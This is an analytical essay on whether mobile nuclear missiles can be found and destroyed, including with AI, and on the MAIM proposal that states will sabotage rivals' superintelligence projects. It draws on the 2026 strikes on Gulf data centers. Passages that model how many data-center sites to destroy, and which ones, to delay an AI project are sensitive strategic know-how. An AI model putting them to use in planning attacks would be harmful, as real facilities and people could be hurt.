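During the war, allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. That is about 70 for every mobile launcher Iraq is thought to have had. However, about 1,000 of the sorties were patrols that attacked something else, and many of the others were against fixed sites. Aircrews and special forces reported destroying around 100 mobile launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq probably owned. Almost all of these seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on a heat sensor. The Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm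 that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, and United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence that they had.

Pilots often failed to attack Scuds even when a launch let them detect and identify the target. They saw a Scud being launched on 42 occasions but kept track of the launch site long enough to attack in only eight. Iraqi crews often fired under low cloud, which made tracking harder.

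The hunt did coincide with a fall in launches. A declassified U.S. Department of Defense account (1996) credits the intensity of the hunt with cutting them from five a day in the first ten days to about one a day for the rest of the war. The Air Force's study attributed the fall to disruption, as aircraft blocked the roads between storage and launch areas and made it riskier for crews to come out. Launches picked up again in the last two weeks, and a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia three days before the fighting ended. Disruption of this kind would do much less for an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state, because a crew kept in hiding still has its missile and could launch it later.

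The Allies had faced a similar problem in 1943 and 1944, when they bombed the German launch sites for V-1 flying bombs in northern France. They identified 96 large sites and bombed them so heavily that the Germans used no more than two. The Germans then switched to small, camouflaged sites that needed little construction, and bombing these had no marked effect on the rate of fire. Kipphut judged that the attacks stopped only when ground troops overran the launch areas.

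### Long and Green's case against the Scud comparison

The political scientists Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds is the wrong guide to a nuclear war. Before the war, the Americans had not studied where the Scuds deployed, and they attacked with aircraft and conventional bombs. The Scud weighs less than half as much as a mobile intercontinental missile, so it is easier to move and hide. Because it was inaccurate and carried a conventional warhead, pilots did not take great risks to destroy it. Iraqi crews also received their orders by landline or courier, so there were few radio signals to intercept.

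Long and Green think outside experts often underestimate American intelligence. In the 1950s most analysts at RAND, including Wohlstetter, believed Soviet secrecy kept the United States from locating Soviet bases. But American officials had already interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners and German scientists who had seen military sites. Spy planes added photographs, and from the summer of 1960 satellites could photograph the whole country. By then Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this work, had concluded that Soviet bombers were "just sitting ducks" because they took six to eight hours to load.

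Submarines provide the strongest evidence for the argument. At a certain depth, sound bends back and forth through the water and can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The US Navy used this effect to detect Soviet submarines with networks of underwater microphones. The microphones gave only a rough position, so the Navy sent patrol aircraft and attack submarines to search the area. An attack submarine then followed the Soviet vessel, sometimes for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, the microphones and aircraft could often find the target again. American submarines followed so closely that in 1970 alone, at least three collided with the Soviet submarines they were trailing.

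Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their firing positions, which made them much easier to detect. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines with longer-range missiles, which could threaten the United States from protected waters near home. Those waters were too shallow for the microphones to hear submarines at long range. The Navy adapted by towing sensitive sonar closer to the Soviet coast and by trailing submarines as they left port. An admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said he had felt "very comfortable" about his ability to attack Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

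There is less evidence on land-based missiles. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile weighing more than 100 tons. That July an American presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to target such missiles. American agencies could trace the missiles' radio signals, but satellites alone could locate the source only to within an area several kilometres wide. Reading the messages would have been more useful, because crews probably reported their positions to headquarters. A missile also travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which might use the radio. Analysts who followed these movements for years could learn which roads and launch sites the crews used.

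Nobody outside the government knows how well this worked. A declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, devotes two pages to the effort, but censors blacked out both. Long and Green also cite a Russian officer who said, based on Western press reports, that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of rail-mobile missiles. A stealthy drone meant to watch the launchers continuously never entered service because the Cold War ended.

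According to the agency's history, planners had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. Against a state with 20 independently hidden launchers, a 75 percent chance of destroying each one would leave five on average. The programme could therefore have met its target in full and still been far from able to disarm a small nuclear state. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

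The argument about radio silence is more persuasive. A state can use couriers and cables, as the Iraqis did, but its launchers then have to stay near cable connections or meet messengers at arranged times. Unless the state had authorized crews in advance to fire, they would have to wait for orders, which would arrive slowly, or not at all if the attack destroyed the leadership.

A state that wants only to make retaliation possible may accept slow delivery of launch orders, since a missile fired a day late can still destroy a city. Long and Green reply that the delay would give American aircraft more time to find the launcher. How much this matters depends on whether those aircraft can stay overhead.

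### North Korea's roads

North Korea is much smaller than the Soviet Union, which improves a searcher's odds. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could observe, and concluded that its mobile missiles were vulnerable to detection and destruction. A Belfer Center policy brief on the article lists radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors among the improvements since 1991. Unlike cameras, radar works at night and through cloud, which removes much of the protection that weather gave Iraqi crews.

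The political scientist Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, called the mapping impressive but thought it could lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times the area of North Korea. A searcher who can observe a road also still has to pick out the launchers from the traffic and follow them. Lieber and Press write in the brief that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", and in 2016 they conceded that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given enough time and motivation.

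North Korea's force makes nuclear launchers harder to identify. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) reports more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and forecasts more. An attacker who cannot tell which launchers have nuclear warheads has to attack all of them. Suppose 20 of the 200 do, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher. On average, two nuclear launchers would survive, the same number as if the state had only those 20, but the attacker would have to find and destroy ten times as many launchers.

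Ludvik adds that in past crises, leaders who considered striking a small nuclear arsenal strongly preferred conventional weapons. None of those crises ended in such a strike. If leaders still have this preference, their searchers must locate the missiles more precisely, because conventional weapons have a smaller margin for error than nuclear ones.

### Israel and the United States against Iran's launchers

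The campaigns against Iran tested several of Long and Green's objections. In June 2025 Israel attacked a missile force that it had studied for years and that regularly threatened its cities. Israel had smuggled attack drones into Iran and had agents inside the Iranian military. CSIS reports that Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in later waves. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

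This was far better than the 1991 result, even if the claim was somewhat inflated, as the claims about Scuds were. Preparation and high stakes clearly helped. But by Israel's own count, two-thirds of the launchers survived. A nuclear state that lost a third of its 20 launchers would still have about 13.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a longer campaign. In early May, a confidential CIA analysis found that Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Separate intelligence assessments estimated that Iran kept about 70 percent of both its mobile launchers and its missile stockpile, according to Khaleej Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). President Trump had publicly said that only 18 or 19 percent of the missiles remained, and the White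 House rejected the assessments and insisted that Iran's military had been crushed.

The assessments were leaked, and they don't show how much of the bombing was aimed at launchers. secretaryrofdefenserock, who sees the war as a repeat of the 1991 Gulf War, admits that launchers may have survived partly because the attackers did not try to destroy them. Iran's mountains are also harder to search than the Iraqi desert, and the Americans had too few surveillance drones to watch more than a fraction of the missile areas.

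American forces often sealed the entrances to Iran's underground sites instead of destroying the sites, partly because they were short of bunker-busting bombs, according to Ynet's *Iran regained operational access to about 70% of missile launchers*. Within about ten weeks of the start of the war, Iran had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile facilities. Sealing a tunnel may therefore gain an attacker some time without destroying what is inside. In a nuclear war, the attacker could use that time to hit the tunnel again, but it would have to keep watching the entrances.

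Months later, the Americans were still unsure how many missiles Iran had. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report from November, puts the American estimate at 1,500 to 2,500. Officials had low confidence in it because missiles in storage or ready for launch are hard to track. The width of that range would matter more than its midpoint to an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival.

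The Iranian record suggests that a well-prepared attacker using conventional weapons can destroy perhaps a quarter to a third of a large mobile missile force in a few weeks. It is less informative about a nuclear strike, because each nuclear weapon could destroy launchers over a larger area, and because the strike would have to succeed almost at once, before crews scattered or fired. Israel and the United States could return to the same areas day after day.

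### Searching for China's launchers

China is a harder case than Iran because it has a large territory and strong air defences. The Chinese analyst Li Bin studied whether American radar satellites could keep Chinese mobile missiles under continuous watch and concluded that this was uncertain at best. Long and Green do not dispute that finding, but they object that Li considered only radar satellites and left out intercepted communications, ground sensors and stealthy drones, which analysts can combine.

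Combining them would help. An intercepted message could tell a drone where to look, and ground sensors could detect a convoy on a particular road. But several of these methods require the searcher to get equipment into the country. Long and Green suggested that a stealthy drone might avoid China's dense coastal defences by flying into the west of the country from Afghanistan. American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so that route is no longer available. An American stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011, though Iran's air defences were much weaker than China's.

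CSIS is pessimistic about the survival of China's missiles, but it also judges that drones and bombers can loiter until a launcher appears only if the attacker controls the sky. The United States could not count on that in a war with China. Without aircraft overhead, it would have to rely on satellites, intercepted signals and recruited agents. These may be enough to learn where launchers usually go, but they are less reliable for following one from minute to minute.

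The attacker also has to get a weapon there in time. By 1988 the US Air Force had studied ways to retarget its land-based missiles faster, and one analysis found that it could redirect ten of them in just under 12 minutes. If the flight takes another half hour, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be 28 kilometres from where the sensor detected it. Weapons based closer to China would have a shorter flight.

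An American search for Chinese launchers outside their garrisons is most likely to succeed when the Americans have learned where the crews go and the crews keep to their habits, and least likely when the launchers are moving between hidden positions they have not used before.

### Whether AI will expose mobile missiles

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM in 2025, suggested that advanced AI might allow a state to find a rival's hidden nuclear forces. If they are right, AI could remove a weaker state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would give that state a strong reason to sabotage the AI projects of a rival that was pulling ahead.

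Paul Bracken, a strategist who studied the problem with tools from business schools, gives the fullest account of how mobile missiles might be found. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) contrasts the Cold War, when satellites passed over only occasionally, with the present, when many sensors can observe a target repeatedly. He lists drone video, security cameras, mobile phones, hacked computers and reports from insiders, and doubts that any one of these would be enough. In his account, AI would decide where to point the sensors, extract the launcher's position from the data and pass it to fast weapons.

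AI would probably help most with identifying launchers, which many pilots failed to do in 1991. *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* (Stanley 2006), an American officer's thesis, put constant surveillance and the ability to tell real targets from other vehicles at the top of its recommendations. The value of better identification to an attacker depends on which kind of error it reduces. Suppose a region has 100 launchers and 100,000 other heavy vehicles, and a detection system flags 95 percent of the launchers it sees.

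| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 10 | 90% | 5 |

Cutting false alarms helps the attacker greatly because it makes an unusable list of targets usable. But it does not find the five missed launchers, which the attacked country would use to retaliate. Better analysis may not find all of them, because some may be under a bridge or inside a tunnel, where no sensor has recorded anything for the software to analyse.

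The defender can also use decoys to make the list worse again. If it puts out 300 decoys that the system flags as often as real launchers, 285 of them end up on the list, and the share of real launchers in the last row falls from 90 percent to 24 percent. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that AI will simply make hidden forces visible, because he expects it to help with this sort of deception as well as with detection. A defender could test its decoys and camouflage with the same kind of detection software.

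Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in 2025 that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, largely because an attacker would need near-perfect success against a rival taking countermeasures. The war in Iran fits their view so far, since most of Iran's launchers survived even though American and Israeli forces had far better sensors and computers in 2026 than the coalition had in 1991. The war is weak evidence about systems much more capable than today's, and Bracken expects rapid progress because the underlying technology comes from commercial firms. But such systems would still need sensors in the right places and weapons that arrive in time, and better analysis alone cannot supply either.

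Small nuclear states may be the exception. Bracken thinks Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to recognise how seriously better tracking threatens their forces. A state with few roads, weak air defences and a handful of launchers might lose its protection to methods that would leave China with dozens of surviving launchers.

The remaining uncertainty is what happens when launchers leave their bases in a crisis. According to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. Analysts can train software on peacetime exercises, but they have no recordings of a full dispersal, and a state can keep some routes and hiding places out of its exercises. The defender's crews would also be doing this for the first time and might make mistakes that the exercises never revealed. Bracken also warns that a full dispersal could provoke the attack it is meant to survive, because the rival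 may take it as preparation for war and fire while it still knows where some launchers are.

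## Working out what an attack on an AI data center would achieve

Destroying a missile permanently removes it from the enemy's second strike. Destroying a data center has a less certain effect, because the owner may still have the model, the people who built it and chips at other sites. An adviser to a trailing power therefore has to estimate how far an attack would set a project back, as well as how likely it is to succeed, since a smaller setback justifies less risk.

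### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the AI company Scale AI at the time. They ask what other states would tolerate if one state were about to become the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

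Its rivals would be in danger whether or not the state kept control of the system. If it did, it could develop new weapons faster than they could respond, perhaps including a missile defense good enough to end their ability to retaliate. If it lost control, the system could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will act to disable a project that threatens to create one.

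*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the danger as urgent because of the possibility of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. It describes an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become decisive.

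They cite two precedents for considering an early attack. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In both cases the target was the weaker side, so a trailing power can't assume its rival will leave it alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible attacks as a ladder. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what a rival is building. It could then move to covert sabotage, which slows a project without revealing that anyone has interfered, and then to open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centers or their power supply come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

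They also claim that MAIM already describes the world. The largest AI projects need huge data centers, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles, and burying them would be slow and very expensive. They write that any state seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". On this view, no treaty is necessary because states only have to recognise the position they are in.

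Even so, they want governments to maintain the standoff deliberately by making the escalation ladder clear to each other, building data centers far from cities, and distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, with inspections if possible. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers. This is modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both would stay vulnerable. The three do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

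Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complain that it is unclear whether all this is a prediction or a recommendation. They treat it as a prediction in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. That is also the more useful reading for an adviser. If the prediction is right, a state's data centers are at risk whether or not it signs an agreement. If it is wrong, an agreement built on the threat of sabotage would introduce a new danger.

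### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a MAIM attack is meant to stop a project before it is finished, whereas a nuclear second strike retaliates for an attack that has already happened. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, acknowledges this difference and compares MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development by force.

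This changes what a state has to protect. Under nuclear deterrence, some of its missiles must survive an attack because it needs them to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state threatens its rival's project with spies, hackers and missiles, few of which depend on its own data centers. A trailing power could lose all its data centers and still be able to sabotage the leader's. It needs its own data centers to stay in the race and keep its AI services running, rather than for deterrence. They could become important for deterrence too if cyberattacks came to depend on AI models that need large numbers of chips.

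Hiding a data center deters an attack less than hiding a missile does, because any missile the attacker fails to find could be used to retaliate, while a missed data center only lets the project continue at a reduced pace.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that AI clearly lacks four of them: a clear trigger for retaliation, the ability to see an attack coming, knowledge of who launched it, and a mutual understanding of the situation. They consider the other three to be in doubt for AI, namely that some retaliatory weapons will survive, that those weapons will reach their targets, and that weapons stay under their owners' control.

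Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state could sabotage a dangerous project anonymously, and it would not need a force that survives a first strike. That makes two of the seven features irrelevant. But a state still has to know when a project has become dangerous, and its attack still has to work.

### What survives, and how long the delay lasts

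An attack would mainly destroy chips and buildings if the owner keeps copies of the model weights elsewhere and the staff are away from the site. Rebuilding a large center would take about two years if it followed the American timetable that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, and a state under export controls may struggle to replace the chips at all.

Suppose a state has ten equal sites and a training job that needs a fixed amount of computing. If the state loses a share f of its sites, the job takes 1/(1 − f) times as long. If it loses three of the ten, the job takes 10/7, or about 1.4, times as long. The table applies this to a job that would take six months on all ten sites.

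| Sites lost | Length of the job, if the attack comes at the start | Delay, if the attack comes at the start | Delay, if the attack comes halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times as long | 0.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 3 | 1.4 times as long | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 5 | 2 times as long | 6 months | 3 months |
| 9 | 10 times as long | 54 months | 27 months |

An attack has to destroy most of the sites to stop a project for years, because losing the last few sites adds the most delay. By the formula, losing three sites instead of one adds about two months, while losing nine instead of five adds four years.

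The last column assumes that the owner has an up-to-date copy of the half-trained model stored somewhere safe. If the attack destroys the only copy, the first three months of work are lost and training has to start over on the seven remaining sites. The delay is then 5.6 months instead of 1.3. Storing a copy elsewhere costs almost nothing compared with the chips.

The calculation also assumes that the seven remaining sites can share the job. If it has to run in one place, the delay depends on whether the attacker hit that place and whether another site is big enough to take over. The calculation further assumes that the state uses all ten sites for training. Suppose instead that five do training and five run finished models for users, roughly the split that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. After losing three sites, a government that cared enough about the project could assign five to training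 and leave two for users. Training would not slow down, but the capacity left for users would fall by 60 percent.

New chips also shorten the delay. A state whose computing capacity doubled every seven to nine months, roughly the worldwide pace, would recover from seven sites to the equivalent of ten in about four months. China may not be able to match this, since export controls limit what it can buy and it already relies on smuggled chips for perhaps a third of its compute, so the same loss would set China back for longer than it would the United States.

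Real sites differ in size. Suppose one of the ten sites holds 40 percent of the chips and the other nine share the rest equally. If an attacker destroys three of the small sites, the job takes 1.25 times as long. If it destroys the large site and two small ones, the job takes 2.1 times as long. An attacker that knows which site is largest can therefore raise the delay on a six-month job from a month and a half to almost seven months with the same number of targets. It may already know this from satellite images, but if not, it could learn it from a list of sites with chip counts.

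The value of a delay depends on how far apart the rivals are. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China. If China destroyed 30 percent of American capacity, the ratio would fall to about 11 to one. If the United States destroyed 30 percent of China's, it would rise to about 23 to one. Neither attack would change which country was ahead. An extra delay of 2.6 months would widen the 6.5-month gap in finished models by 40 percent. A state that expected a recursion within the year might value this highly, but otherwise it would be a small gain for an act of war.

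The attacker may also have the easier option of stealing the model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model's weights if it wanted to, which would let it stay competitive without attacking anything. A reader defending MAIM in the comments under their essay suggested that theft is itself a kind of MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. The leading power gains little from stealing a weaker model, so if it wants to widen the gap, it has to damage its rival's project.

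### The attacks on data centers in 2026

Iran, the United States and Israel have now shown what physical attacks on data centers can do. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States had hit at least five data centers in the Gulf region by early August. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data center industry body, as saying that the March strikes on Amazon were the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies.

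Reports disagree about when the attacks began, but Amazon's notices largely settle the dates as 1 March in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 2 March in Bahrain. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the company as saying that objects struck a UAE site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, or 4:30 p.m. local time. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) reports that errors in Bahrain began shortly before 10 p.m. Pacific time that day, which was the morning of 2 March there.

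War damage or drones had disrupted Amazon's Bahrain sites at least three times by 30 April, the date CNN gives for the "initial" attack there. That is almost certainly the date of a notice, since TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon last updated its public status page that day. Amazon was still trying to restore some of the sites in September, although Pingoru's outage-tracking page, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), marks the outage as resolved on 21 April.

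| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE | Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites | Amazon |
| 2 March | Bahrain | A drone strike nearby damaged an Amazon site | Amazon |
| 11 March | Tehran | An airstrike hit a state bank's data center | Press reports |
| About 23 March | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupted Amazon's services again | Amazon, through Reuters |
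| 1 April | Bahrain | An Iranian strike damaged an Amazon site | Press reports; Bahrain confirmed a fire at an unnamed company |
| 5 April | Tehran | A US-Israeli strike hit a university data center | Iranian media |
| 21 and 24 July | Bahrain | Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon buildings | Iranian claims |

*AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (w.media, 2026) reports the late March disruption. *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* (Republic World) reports the April strike, citing the Financial Times. According to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, the April strike came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the branch of its armed forces responsible for most of its missiles, threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple.

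Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. They said they attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon provides cloud services to American military intelligence. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that for Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". As far as the public record shows, no government had declared these sites to Iran before it compiled the list.

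The evidence for the July attacks is weaker. The Guards said on 21 July that they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but according to TechSpot, neither Amazon nor the American or Bahraini government confirmed it. Three days later, *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, carried the Guards' claim that they had destroyed the remaining building. CNN says satellite images showed extensive damage to the facility, but does not say which attack caused it. Amazon's Bahrain services had already been offline for months, so the July missiles could only make rebuilding harder.

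The Iranian bank was Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese report relaying CNN's count, includes a Tehran bank's data center in the five, so the Bank Sepah strike is probably the American strike that CNN means. Newsit's *ΗΠΑ-Ισραήλ* (2026), a Greek report, attributes it to the United States and Israel together. Yeshiva World News' *Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center* reports that the strike came while the bank was processing military pay, a day after an apparent cyberattack, possibly by the same side, had disrupted its services.

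### The damage and the recovery

Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The drones shut the buildings down without destroying them, and the company warned from the start that recovery would be slow.

Amazon groups its data centers into regions, each with several zones that have separate power and cooling. According to Tom's Hardware, the company designed this arrangement so that customers could keep working if one zone failed. The strikes in the UAE disabled two of the three zones there. Spreading sites within one region protects well against accidents, which usually affect one place at a time, but an attacker can choose to hit several at once.

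Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 15 September, 28 weeks after the first strike, Amazon gave up on recovering data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including one that had been running normally in early March. It promised customers in Bahrain a further update in early 2027, at least ten months after the first strike.

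Most customers had moved by then, either by restoring backups in other regions or by copying whatever data they could still reach, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*. Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for recovering the data in Bahrain that customers had not moved in time. This supports the earlier calculation about model weights. A developer with a copy in another country would have lost computing time, and one without a copy could have lost the model.

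### What the strikes imply for frontier AI projects

Frontier AI projects train the most capable models, and no leading AI developer is reported to have been training such a model at any of the sites that were hit. Iran wanted to impose economic costs and hurt American military computing, and the Bank Sepah strike interfered with soldiers' pay. Neither side is reported to have said it was trying to stop a rival from gaining a lead in AI.

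The strike on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran is the closest case. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026), citing Iran's Fars News Agency, reports that the university's data center supported the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services. The report relies on Iranian media and gives no American or Israeli explanation for the strike. Iran was far from an AI monopoly, so even a deliberate attack on its AI platform would not have met the condition MAIM sets for sabotage.

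The attacks do weaken one argument against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. By the summer of 2026, both sides in a war had attacked data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja had predicted that norms would change as governments came to fear superintelligence, but that fear was not the reason for these attacks. Attacking a data center during a war is also a much smaller step than starting a war by attacking one.

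The physical lesson applies more directly. Cheap Iranian drones shut down well-built cloud sites for more than half a year, and frontier AI sites would be more valuable targets. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, puts the cost of an AI data center at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of power and describes such sites as far larger than the ones Iran hit. A larger site may take more weapons to disable, but a developer that puts most of its chips in one place has fewer sites to fall back on.

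Amazon's customers also recovered more easily than a frontier developer could. A bank can move its software to another region within days or weeks because Amazon has spare machines there. A training job that uses most of a country's best chips can't be moved to comparable hardware elsewhere, so the delay formula applies in full.

The biggest difference is that Iran, the UAE and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China do. The campaign therefore gives little indication of whether either would strike the other's territory.

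### Where the threshold for an attack would lie

A state that threatens sabotage has to say, or at least know, what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney think AI development has no trigger as clear as a missile launch. A developer could approach superintelligence in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. David Abecassis grants that a recursion might be a recognisable threshold but thinks it could be over in days or weeks, before a rival had time to act.

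Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable threshold, and that most projections say it would take months to years to reach superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise thresholds. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. States could start with a vague threshold and clarify it through regular talks.

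The cyberattack example is weaker than it looks, because everyone can see a power grid fail and the attacker knows that it has attacked. A recursion takes place inside a company, which may hand its research over to AI one task at a time, with no obvious moment when the AI is doing all of it. Outsiders also have trouble observing AI progress, and the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the line had been crossed.

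Under the delay formula, a rival that destroys three of ten sites on the first day gains 2.6 months if the recursion would have taken six months, but only 12 days if it would have taken four weeks. An attacker facing a fast recursion would therefore have to destroy nearly everything or attack repeatedly, and could not rely on the modest steps at the bottom of the ladder. An earlier threshold, such as a limit on computing power, would leave more time, but it would also catch projects that pose no danger. A trailing power with a declared stock of chips might cross it for ordinary commercial reasons.

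### Whether the threat would stop anyone

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that even a credible threat of attack would work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that halts its program bears "essentially the same costs" as one that is attacked, because both lose the program, so a state that badly wants superintelligence might as well try to build it.

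This argument depends heavily on the losses an attack would cause beyond the project itself. Let V be the value of finishing the project, p the chance that a rival's attack ends it, and C the other losses from the attack, such as the data centers. Continuing is worth (1 − p)V − pC, compared with zero for stopping. If C is zero, continuing is better unless the attack is certain to succeed, which is the RAND argument. If p is 0.5, the threat deters only when C is larger than V. If p is 0.9, it deters when C is larger than a ninth of V.

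The RAND argument therefore applies best to covert sabotage, because the owner of a ruined training job loses little beyond the project. It applies less well to physical strikes, because losing several gigawatts of data centers would cost a state hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas a state that stopped voluntarily could use them for other things. But the attacks that would do the victim the most damage are also the ones a rival would be most reluctant to carry out.

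Hendrycks and Khoja do not rely on deterrence working perfectly. Even a determined state might choose less risky ways of building AI if its rivals tied their threats specifically to recursion. Protecting its project would leave the state less money for research, and fortifying its sites and refusing to talk would reveal what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs once it understood the likely response.

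These are reasonable claims about a project that rivals can slow down but not stop. They are weaker evidence that the threat prevents dangerous projects, which is what deterrence usually means. They also leave a problem for a trailing power, because a rival could interpret protective measures as a sign of hostile intent even when the state taking them only feared an attack.

### Whether an attack would lead to war

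Fear of retaliation might stop a state from carrying out a MAIM attack. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might guess this and ignore China's threat to attack. Rehman and colleagues add that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might attack too early. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

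Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that threatening its project is a form of self-defense. They accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence. Without an agreed escalation ladder, a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

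They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. Whether MAIM reduces it depends on whether the victim of an attack can recognise it as a limited step. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to communicate growing alarm, but Hendrycks and colleagues also value covert sabotage because a victim may mistake it for a technical fault. These aims conflict, because an attack that nobody notices can slow a project but cannot communicate alarm. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because in a tense period a developer whose training job fails by accident may blame a rival, and its government may retaliate for an attack that never took place.

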